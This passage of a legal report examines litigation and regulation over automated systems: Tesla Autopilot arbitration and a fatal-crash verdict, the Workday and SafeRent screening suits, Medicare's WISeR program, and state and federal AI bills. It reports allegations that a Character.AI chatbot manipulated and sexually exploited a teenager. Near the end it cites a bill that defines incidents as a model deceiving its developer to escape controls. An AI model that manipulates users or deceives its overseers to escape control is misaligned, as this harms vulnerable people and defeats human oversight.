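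If the ruling stands, buyers who avoided arbitration may be worse off than those who did not. Lin had found that hardly any of them would have reason to sue alone, because each had lost too little to justify the cost. Buyers bound by the arbitration clause can have Tesla pay for the arbitrator.

### A crash victim who never ordered the car

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

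Neither Angulo nor Benavides Leon had ordered McGee's car, so Tesla had no arbitration agreement with them to enforce. Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami. In August 2025 the jury found that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. Parameter calls this the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash.

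The jury had to work out the victims' losses, divide the blame, and decide whether to punish Tesla. It held Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share for each plaintiff, from which the full losses follow:

| | Full loss (approximate) | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
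| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Tesla owes | | $242.6 million |

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. After the trial, it argued in a motion that the verdict violated Florida law and that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury, Electrek (2026) reports. Tesla also argued that a company should not pay for what a distracted driver did. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in a decision made public on February 20, 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

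The punitive damages may be the weakest part of the verdict. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensatory damages, but a court could apply that limit to the full $129 million or only to Tesla's share. The first reading gives a cap of $387 million, well above the punitive award. The second gives a cap of about $128 million, which would cut the total Tesla owes to roughly $170 million.

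Tesla's appeal is in the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the court to vacate the verdict, objecting to the size of the punitive award and to any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The second objection concerns the merits. Tesla has had to argue in public about whether its product was safe enough, but it has not yet had to do so at a trial of the buyers' financial claims.

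Not everyone outside the contract gets a jury. Courts sometimes bind people who claim a benefit under someone else's agreement, and states disagree about whether a dead person's arbitration clause binds relatives who sue over the death. In *Yeh v. Tesla, Inc.* (2023), a federal judge in the Northern District of California sent a Tesla owner and his one-year-old son to arbitration in their privacy suit over video from their car's cameras. Job applicants and tenants who sue the maker of a screening program often have no contract with it, so their position is closer to Angulo's.

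### What arbitration gave one buyer

Dobin paid $10,000 for Full Self-Driving, hoping it would help his wife stay independent as she became less mobile. Tesla then required drivers to earn a "safety score" before it would switch on the software, and he said no purchase document mentioned this. He waited the 60 days the contract required, then filed for arbitration. Nearly a year later he had a hearing over Zoom, where Tesla had two lawyers and a technician, according to Benzinga. On June 30, 2025, the arbitrator found that Tesla had broken the agreement by not disclosing the score requirement and awarded him $10,600, the price plus tax. Tesla also had to pay almost $8,000 in arbitration fees, Electrek (2025) reports.

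Dobin's arbitration is quite good evidence that the process can be as quick and cheap as its defenders say. The buyers' class action is more than four years old and has not reached a trial. But Dobin has practiced law for nearly 40 years and handles arbitrations himself, so he didn't pay anyone to represent him. A buyer who had to hire a lawyer could easily spend most of the refund on fees.

His win also does not bind other arbitrators or require Tesla to refund other customers. People know about it because Dobin chose to talk about it. Robodebt's tribunal decisions likewise stayed unknown unless someone publicized them. Electrek has found only a few refunds through arbitration or small claims court, and calls them rare given the number of buyers.

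A wrong arbitration award is hard to correct, whichever side it favors. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit left in place Tesla's arbitration win against a Black former employee who had alleged racial discrimination, because the employee did not meet the "high bar" for overturning an award (Berg (2026), in *9th Circ. Backs Tesla In Challenge To Race Bias Arbitration*).

### How often people file and win

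The best-known count, now mostly out of date, comes from a 2015 study that Congress ordered from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency. It found 1,847 AAA disputes filed from 2010 to 2012, about 616 a year, over products such as credit cards, payday loans and car loans. Tens of millions of people used these products, so the number of disputes was tiny.

Arbitrators decided 158 consumers' claims from disputes filed in the first two of those years and awarded some relief in 32, about 20 percent. Companies won some relief in 227 of the 244 disputes in which arbitrators decided their claims, or 93 percent. This gap is weaker evidence against arbitration than it seems, because company claims were typically about unpaid debts, which are easy to prove, and strong consumer claims may settle early. The low number of filings is harder to discount. The bureau also counted about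 $2.7 billion in relief, including fees and expenses, from class settlements in consumer finance over a five-year period. It banned class waivers in many financial contracts in 2017, but Congress repealed the ban before companies had to comply.

Later figures are more favorable to arbitration. A 2022 study for the Chamber's Institute for Legal Reform found that consumers won roughly four in ten arbitrations that ended in an award and about three in ten comparable court cases. The sponsor has an interest in that result. More importantly, neither rate covers people who never filed, many of whom a class action would have included.

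### Thousands of individual claims at once

Lawyers eventually noticed that the companies' promise to pay the fees could work against them. In a mass arbitration, one law firm signs up thousands of customers or workers and files a separate claim for each. The clause forbids combining the claims, so the company owes fees on every one before anyone decides whether it did anything wrong. After Gilliam's ruling, Andrew Kirtley, a lawyer for some of the Tesla buyers, said he was ready to file thousands of cases (Carrier Management (2023)). Dobin's arbitration cost Tesla almost $8,000. At that rate, 3,000 cases would cost about $24 million in fees, though most would probably settle before a hearing and cost less.

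DoorDash, the food delivery company, received a bill in 2019 for about $12 million in arbitration fees on 6,250 couriers' claims and did not pay it. The next year Judge William Alsup ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 of them, remarking on the irony that the company now preferred a class settlement. Amazon faced about 75,000 arbitration claims over its Echo speakers and in 2021 dropped its arbitration clause, so its customers could sue in court again.

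Other companies rewrote their clauses, often to let a few cases go ahead while the rest wait. They have a fair reason, because mass filings can include people who were never customers, and a company may settle weak claims just to avoid arbitration fees. But Verizon's clause allowed only ten cases at a time, and in 2022 a California judge refused to enforce it after calculating that 2,712 customers would need about 156 years to finish. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also rejected rules from Ticketmaster's parent, Live Nation, that let a few early cases bind thousands of customers who had no chance to take part.

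Companies have had successes too. The Seventh Circuit held in 2024 that a judge should not have ordered Samsung to pay millions in arbitration fees for some 35,000 claims, partly because the customers had not proved they had agreements with the company. The AAA now charges a company facing a mass filing a flat fee at the start instead of a fee for every case.

A company that ignores the AAA's rules can also lose its right to arbitrate. The Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause where the company tried to comply with the rules only after a customer had filed a class action, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025). In one state, a person who files a class action can in effect opt the whole class out of arbitration, even if the contract says otherwise. The Supreme Court declined to review that rule in January 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Under such a rule,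 the Tesla buyers might not have needed to send thousands of separate opt-out letters.

### The terms a 15-year-old accepted

On September 16, 2025, a mother using the name Jane Doe testified to a Senate subcommittee about Character.AI, an app whose users talk with invented characters (Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*). She said Apple's app store had described it as "fun and safe" for ages 12 and up (Senator Josh Hawley's office's *ICYMI* (2025)). She alleges that the chatbot exposed her son to sexual exploitation and manipulation and that he began to harm himself (Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025)). She had sued the company in 2024.

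By the time of the hearing, her case had gone to arbitration. She told the senators that Character.AI was relying on terms limiting its liability to $100, which her son had "supposedly" accepted at 15 (Futurism's *Safety Last*). If that limit holds, it hardly matters whether a judge or an arbitrator hears the claim.

She has decent arguments against the terms. In most states a person under 18 can cancel most contracts, and she may have claims of her own that do not depend on anything her son agreed to. A 2022 federal law also lets people refuse to arbitrate sexual harassment and assault disputes, though it is not obvious that a chatbot's messages count. But many clauses let the arbitrator decide whether the clause applies. Gilliam decided that question himself only because Tesla's contract mentioned "a court or arbitrator".

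Another mother at the hearing, Megan Garcia, has been able to sue in open court. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after using the same app, and a Florida court refused to dismiss her case against Character.AI and Google. Garcia said she had still not seen her son's last messages because Character.AI claimed they were confidential trade secrets.

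## Workday and SafeRent: screening cases that passed the early tests

Two lawsuits over software that screens job or rental applicants got past the rules that stopped many earlier claims. The case over Workday's hiring software is awaiting a ruling on class certification, and the case over SafeRent's tenant score settled in 2024. No court has decided whether either product discriminates.

### A rejection before 2 a.m.

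Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. Once he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

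Mobley believes the software made or steered these decisions. Judge Rita Lin set out his allegations in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Employers use Workday's platform to collect and process applications, and the company advertised that it could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Some employers also required personality tests, on which Mobley says people with depression tend to do worse. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares an application with the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday denies that it recommends applicants or screens them out.

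Mobley's surviving claims rely on disparate impact, the rule that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if no one intended that. He must identify the practice and show that it caused a significant gap between groups. The defendant can then try to justify the practice, for instance as necessary for the job.

### One form before suing

Before suing over most kinds of job discrimination, a person must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws. The deadline is 300 days after the rejection in states with their own anti-discrimination agency and 180 days elsewhere. The EEOC then notifies the employer and can investigate or arrange a settlement.

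An applicant who has filed a charge with the EEOC can sue without waiting for it to decide who is right or going through a series of appeals. For a race, sex or disability claim, she can ask after 180 days for a letter that lets her sue, and she then has 90 days to do so. For an age claim, she only has to wait 60 days after filing. Mobley filed his charge in June 2021, the EEOC dismissed it in November 2022, and he sued in February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025).

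The requirement can still limit plaintiffs, because a lawsuit generally cannot go far beyond what the charge covered. Workday argued that Mobley had not exhausted his intentional discrimination claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Lin eventually dismissed them on a different ground, that Mobley had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday meant to discriminate.

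### When a vendor counts as an employer

Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him file another. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she found that he had relied too heavily on his own experience to show a wider disparity, and she could not tell "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging.

The harder question was whether the discrimination statutes applied to Workday at all. The statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday had neither considered Mobley for a job of its own nor found him one elsewhere. In July 2024 Lin rejected the employment agency theory because Mobley had found the postings himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and several federal appeals courts have held that a company becomes an agent when an employer hands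 it a task that employers traditionally perform. Lin thought rejecting applicants was clearly such a task, and she saw no reason to treat it differently because software did it.

She excluded tools that only carry out the employer's instructions. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet program has taken no part in the decision.

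Lin also worried that nobody would be responsible if the vendor were not. At the hearing she asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer who did not know about the design could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Her example is convincing but does not quite fit what remains of the case, because she dismissed the intentional claims in the same order. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing how its software works, so Mobley could already sue the employers. The practical advantage of suing the vendor is that he can bring one case about 100 rejections instead of 100 cases about one rejection each, none of which would show a pattern.

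No appeals court has reviewed Lin's reading. The Ninth Circuit held in 1993 that individual supervisors are not liable as their employer's agents, and Workday argued that this ruled out its own liability. Lin answered that the Ninth Circuit had wanted to protect individuals with limited means and had assumed that employers could control their own staff, and that neither reason applies to a large software company.

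### Fifteen thousand people sign up

Workers can bring age discrimination claims as a group through a collective action, which covers only people who choose to join. Judges in the Ninth Circuit usually handle certification in two steps. The first requires little more than plausible allegations of a shared policy, and it only allows the plaintiffs to notify others who might join. The second comes after the parties have exchanged evidence, when the defendant can ask the judge to decertify the group, or break it up.

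Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Workday argued that it makes no recommendations, so the collective had no members. Lin answered that a "low" skills match reported to an employer could count as a denied recommendation. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so notifying applicants might invite hundreds of millions of claims. Lin ruled that widespread alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

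Applicants generally can't tell whether an employer has switched on Workday's AI features. Lin's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) therefore had them use an online form to list the employers they had applied to. An outside administrator checked their answers against a confidential list of employers that had used the features, and only people with a match could join. HR Dive reports that the plaintiffs had wanted applicants to choose from a list of all Workday's customers, but Workday objected, and Lin accepted that disclosing the list could harm the company.

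The plaintiffs had to pay for the notice and spread it through social media, although Workday's platform would have been the obvious place to reach applicants. Lin approved the final plan on December 2, 2025. Applicants had to respond by March 7, 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. More than 15,000 joined, a tiny fraction of the number Workday had warned about.

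### The rulings of 2026

The plaintiffs' lawyers nearly damaged the case. In January 2026, two days before their request for class certification was due, Lin wrote in her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the lawyers appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel". They had subpoenaed no third parties and seemed not to have opened whole volumes of Workday's documents for months. She cancelled the deadline and ordered them to explain how they would do better.

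On March 6 Lin considered whether job applicants can bring a disparate impact claim over age. Workday cited rulings by two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, that only employees can. The relevant clause protects a person's "status as an employee", which gives that reading some support. Lin disagreed, and was not persuaded by Workday's argument that *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, stopped courts from following the EEOC's view. Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that *Loper Bright* lets judges disagree with agencies but does not stop them from agreeing.

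In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately because an appeal would not end the case any sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). An applicant in Chicago or Miami can therefore join the California lawsuit, although a court in either city would dismiss the same claim.

The plaintiffs' claims under California's discrimination law failed in March because the complaint did not connect applicants from other states to California. The plaintiffs amended it to say that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and Lin let the claims proceed on June 22, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. These claims could keep the case alive if an appeals court rejected Lin's reading of the federal statutes, since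 California's highest court held in 2023 that an employer's agents can be directly liable under the state law.

| Claim against Workday | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact by race, age and disability, as the employers' agent | Goes forward |
| Liability as an employment agency | Dismissed, July 2024 |
| Intentional discrimination | Dismissed, July 2024 |
| California discrimination law | Dismissed in March 2026, revived in June |
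| Jill Hughes's disability claim (asthma and past cancer) | Dismissed in March 2026, revived in June |
| FaithLinh Rowe's race claim as an Asian American | Dismissed in June 2026, added without permission |
| Liability for screening applicants to Workday's own jobs | Struck in June 2026, added without permission |

Hughes revived her claim by alleging that software can infer illness from gaps such as medical leave, even if an applicant never mentions her health.

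### The tenant score

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman, applied for an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent directly to the landlord, and had paid her rent on time for more than 15 years. The management company ordered a report from SafeRent, which scored her 324 on a scale from 200 to 800 and recommended declining her application. The management company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

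SafeRent calculated the score from eviction records and credit history, including debts unrelated to rent. Louis and others sued in federal court in Massachusetts in 2022, alleging that the score ignored vouchers. If the rent is $1,800 and a voucher covers $1,300, the tenant owes only $500, but a score that ignores the voucher rates her as if she owed the full $1,800. The plaintiffs argued that the score disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic renters, who are more likely to use vouchers and have lower credit scores on average.

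SafeRent does not rent out apartments, but the Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one because of race. The Act's text does not limit this ban to landlords. The Justice Department and the federal housing department supported this reading, and in July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the housing discrimination claim against SafeRent proceed. She did not need to find that SafeRent was the landlord's agent.

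The same month, a federal judge in Connecticut ruled for the same company, under its earlier name of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, in a lawsuit over criminal-record checks. After a trial, she held that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to the company because the landlord had made the decision. The plaintiffs appealed.

*Louis* ended before trial, in November 2024, when the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million, split roughly evenly between the renters and their lawyers' fees and costs. SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation on applicants with vouchers unless an outside organization had validated the score. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether the score discriminated, since Kelley had decided only that the complaint described a violation.

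### Why the usual rules did not apply

Neither case went to arbitration, because the employers and landlords bought the software and the applicants had signed no agreement with its maker. That could change for job applicants, because Mobley had to create a username and password on the Workday platform, and a vendor could easily add an arbitration clause to such a page.

Preemption ended most of the claims against UnitedHealth, but Mobley and Louis relied mainly on federal statutes that give people a private right of action and leave states free to add their own protections.

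Louis lost an apartment, which is a concrete injury, unlike the unsent alerts in TransUnion's files. Lin went further in the Workday case, reasoning that applicants who have to compete on unequal terms are injured even if they would not have got the job, so they can seek an order to stop the practice. To get damages, they may have to prove that they were serious candidates.

Exhaustion was also much easier for Mobley and Louis than for the Medicare patients, who faced four levels of appeal. Mobley only had to file a charge and wait, and the Fair Housing Act let Louis go straight to court.

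### "None of the decisions they challenge"

Both vendors' main defence is that their customers make the decisions. In November 2026 Workday described itself to the court as a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and Workday says each chooses which features to use and how to configure them. SafeRent likewise argued that landlords made the decisions.

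The defence has a reasonable basis, because a vendor cannot know why a manager in Ohio preferred one candidate to another. If it had to answer for every customer's choices, it might charge more or stop selling a useful tool. But the argument is weak when the customer treats the software's output as final, as the company that turned Louis away apparently did. UnitedHealth and its patients have a similar disagreement over whether physicians weighed nH Predict's estimates or simply followed them. Customers may also differ in how much they rely on the software, so the defence also supports an argument against class actions.

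### The evidence the applicants lack

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse to certify nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability, and to decertify the age collective. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. Passing the administrator's check shows only that an employer on the list had used the features. The plaintiffs must now prove that the software did not recommend the people who joined. Three of Cigna's members lost most of their claims over a similar lack of proof.

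Workday also points to the plaintiffs' sworn statements, which cover 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. Applicants reported being rejected or hearing nothing from both groups. This hurts the plaintiffs' case but does not settle it, because most applications fail anyway. If the software cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 3 percent to 2 percent, hardly any of them would notice from their own results.

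Detecting a gap like that requires scores and ages for whole groups of applicants, both under 40 and 40 or over. If a tool rates 1,000 applicants from each group and gives 300 of the younger and 200 of the older a rating of "good" or better, the older group's rate is two-thirds of the younger group's. That is below the four-fifths ratio that federal agencies have long used as a rough warning sign. The 15,000 people who joined were all 40 or over, so their data alone cannot show such a gap. Workday says the data it handed over do not include ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age and would not give an opinion on causation. Graduation years could stand in for age, as Lin suggested in 2025, though only roughly.

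Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the results because the company's lawyers had curated the data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A fair reason for the rule is that companies might test less if the results could be used against them, but the plaintiffs now have to reconstruct an analysis that Workday may already have.

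Both sides can cite *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) on class certification. The Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart as a class because individual managers had made the pay and promotion decisions. It also indicated that a biased test given to every applicant would be different. The plaintiffs say Workday's software is like that test. Workday answers that two different companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data. Judge Lin may be cautious because the Ninth Circuit overturned her Tesla class in October 2026, finding too many individual questions.

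### An agency that no longer pursues these claims

The EEOC backed Mobley in 2024, when Workday moved to dismiss his case. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC's guidance on measuring the effects of hiring software has also disappeared, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported on an internal EEOC memo directing staff to close pending disparate impact charges by the end of that month. The administration argues that disparate impact liability pushes employers to make decisions by race and sex to avoid lawsuits over their statistics.

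The order did not change the statutes, so a person whose charge the EEOC closes can still sue, and she may get to court sooner. But she loses an investigator who could demand the employer's records at no cost to her, and an agency that might have sued or negotiated on her behalf. Closing the charge also starts the 90-day limit for suing, so she has three months to find a lawyer for a case whose evidence is mostly in the files of an employer and its vendor. Renters lose less because they never had to start with an agency.

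Private groups can replace some of this help. The advocacy group AARP filed a brief in early 2026 supporting the plaintiffs on the age claim, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. But AARP cannot order an employer to hand over records. A rejected applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC, although the agency has stopped investigating this kind of claim. The chance of an investigation was one of the main reasons for requiring the charge.

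## Regulators and legislatures as substitutes for lawsuits

The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact matters because a regulator can often act when a private plaintiff cannot. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let the agency seek money for a fired grill operator even though he had agreed to arbitrate any dispute with the restaurant chain. The agreement did not bind the EEOC because the agency had not signed it. Regulators also don't need a judge to certify a class, and they can usually demand a company's records before deciding whether to sue.

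### What Medicare's regulator can do to an insurer

CMS, which runs Medicare, can fine a Medicare Advantage insurer, stop it from enrolling new members or end its contract. For a violation that harmed members, the basic maximum fine is $25,000 before adjustment for inflation, so a ban on enrollment is usually the more serious threat. From January 2016 to June 2017, CMS barred Cigna from enrolling new people in its Medicare plans after finding that it had wrongly denied care and drugs. Fines go to the government, and a patient wrongly refused care must still win her own appeal.

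In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help decide coverage, but that each decision must reflect the individual patient's circumstances. It also said that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending someone's care. The UnitedHealth and Humana members allege a similar practice. CMS based its position on existing coverage rules, so it needs no new law to punish an insurer for doing this. It proposed further rules on AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

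The preemption rulings make this enforcement more important. When Judge Tunheim dismissed the bad faith claim against UnitedHealth, he left the reasonableness of its denials to federal rules, which CMS enforces. The patients may eventually learn more about what CMS did, because Judge Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about government investigations of nH Predict.

### WISeR: the regulator tries the software itself

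On January 1, 2026, CMS began its own trial of AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly and in which doctors have rarely needed approval in advance. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, patients in six states now need approval for more than a dozen procedures, reports Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. Private technology companies review the requests and receive a share of what Medicare saves. CMS announced the program within days of celebrating private insurers' pledge to cut back on prior authorization, notes Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*

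CMS chose services it thinks doctors overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine. In the first six months, use of those injections fell by about 15 percent relative to other states and use of the other targeted services by about 20 percent, while use of untargeted services hardly changed. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, takes these figures from a study in the medical journal JAMA. They are decent evidence that the program reduces use of the services it targets, but they can't show how many of the patients who went without an injection needed one, and the data include people who are not on Medicare.

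There were serious delays at the start. By February 6 the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, although it was supposed to decide within three days. The Arizona contractor had sent no letters. CMS was at least monitoring the contractors, since it demanded corrections and threatened to withhold the Ohio contractor's pay. The public learned all this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for the records.

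Cohen (2026), writing for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. Hanson, who looked at a later batch of letters, cautions that they do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. In Washington State, 16 hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone.

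Nobody can appeal a refusal until the doctor has treated the patient and Medicare has refused to pay, because CMS treats a refused request as advice about a future bill. Until then, the doctor may resubmit the request as often as she likes. The first appeal goes to the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims, not to the technology company. Further appeals go to a second contractor and then through the same two hearings that the UnitedHealth patients faced before they could sue.

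In *Heckler v. Ringer*, the 1984 ruling behind the nH Predict decisions, Freeman Ringer could not afford an operation that Medicare had refused to cover. The Supreme Court held that he had to have the operation and submit a claim before a court could hear his case. Under WISeR, CMS tries to prevent careless refusals by requiring a clinician to review each one and by denying a contractor its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The second safeguard is weakened because a patient who gives up on the treatment never has a bill to appeal.

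Congress could also stop the program. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to lawmakers before it took effect. In July the Senate rejected a motion to take up a repeal, 46 to 50. A House committee approved a ban on funding the program, but Congress instead passed a stopgap spending law that left the program running. That law expires on December 11.

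### State laws and who may enforce them

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires software that reviews insurance claims to consider the patient's own medical history, and it lets only doctors and other qualified professionals refuse claims on grounds of medical necessity. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by software in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The legislature postponed that law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that starts on January 1, 2027. The new law will require companies to tell people when software plays a substantial part in such a decision, explain an unfavorable result and offer a human review.

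| Law | What it covers | Who enforces it | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Software that reviews health insurance claims | State insurance regulators | Not under SB 1120 itself |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Important decisions about jobs, homes, loans and similar matters | Attorney general | No |
| Texas HB 149, from 2026 | Intentional discrimination and a few other harmful uses of AI | Attorney general | No |
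| Illinois HB 3773, from 2026 | Discrimination through AI in employment | State human rights agency | Yes, after filing a charge |

Californians have two ways around the limit on SB 1120. Samantha Dababneh is using the state's Unfair Competition Law to enforce an older version of the same requirement against Cigna, though that law allows refunds and court orders but not damages. A plan member can also ask the state for an independent medical review, and if the reviewers find the treatment necessary, the plan must pay for it. Neither helps people in self-funded employer plans, which state insurance laws do not cover.

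Texas gives a company 60 days to fix a violation of its AI law before the attorney general can sue. This helps companies that make honest mistakes, but it also removes much of the reason to check software before someone complains. Illinois amended its civil rights law instead of writing a separate AI statute, so applicants and employees kept their existing right to sue.

States can sometimes police automated decisions without a special statute. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the attorney general accused it of using an underwriting model that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, among others. The attorney general relied on existing consumer protection and lending laws.

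### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also ordered the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and use some broadband grants as leverage against states that have them. Supporters argue for uniform national rules, much as UnitedHealth does about Medicare. But a president cannot displace state law by order. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can do that, so the task force must persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

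The order singled out Colorado's 2024 statute. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the statute's duty to prevent discrimination itself violated equal protection. The legislature replaced the statute the next month, before a court had ruled on the argument.

Congress came closer to preempting state AI laws in the summer. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have displaced specific laws in California, New York and Illinois.

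By December Trahan had revised FRONTIER, and two rival proposals had appeared: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a House draft with one Republican sponsor. None of the three preempts stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies.

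### Liability in the SAFE AI draft

These bills mostly aim to prevent disasters. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the July version of FRONTIER defines a "critical safety incident" as theft of a model, catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. An agent misreading a payment file probably fits none of these, though a lawyer could argue that it counts as "loss of control".

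SAFE AI goes further, because it would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The typical beneficiary would be a bystander like Dillon Angulo in the Tesla case. But "unintended" will be hard to apply to automated decisions. If a company tells an agent to close unpaid accounts and it closes paid ones, the company intended to close accounts, but not those accounts. The proposal also covers only frontier models, the most advanced ones, so it would exclude a rule-based program like Michigan's MiDAS, no matter how many people it accused.

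For small losses, the enforcement provisions will matter as much as the duty. Customers would need the right to bring their own lawsuits, to sue as a group, and to do both despite an arbitration clause. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, emphasized civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models when it announced the outline in November. Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months.

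Other proposals focus on lawsuits. Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The Trump administration now also supports using legal liability to enforce AI safety, but it is unresolved who would pay (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

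The advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model bill that addresses several threshold rules. It would allow individual and class lawsuits, ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, and give people six years to sue after discovering an injury. Its strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, covers only catastrophic harm, while threshold rules most often stop people who have lost a few hundred dollars.

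### Europe's presumptions

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

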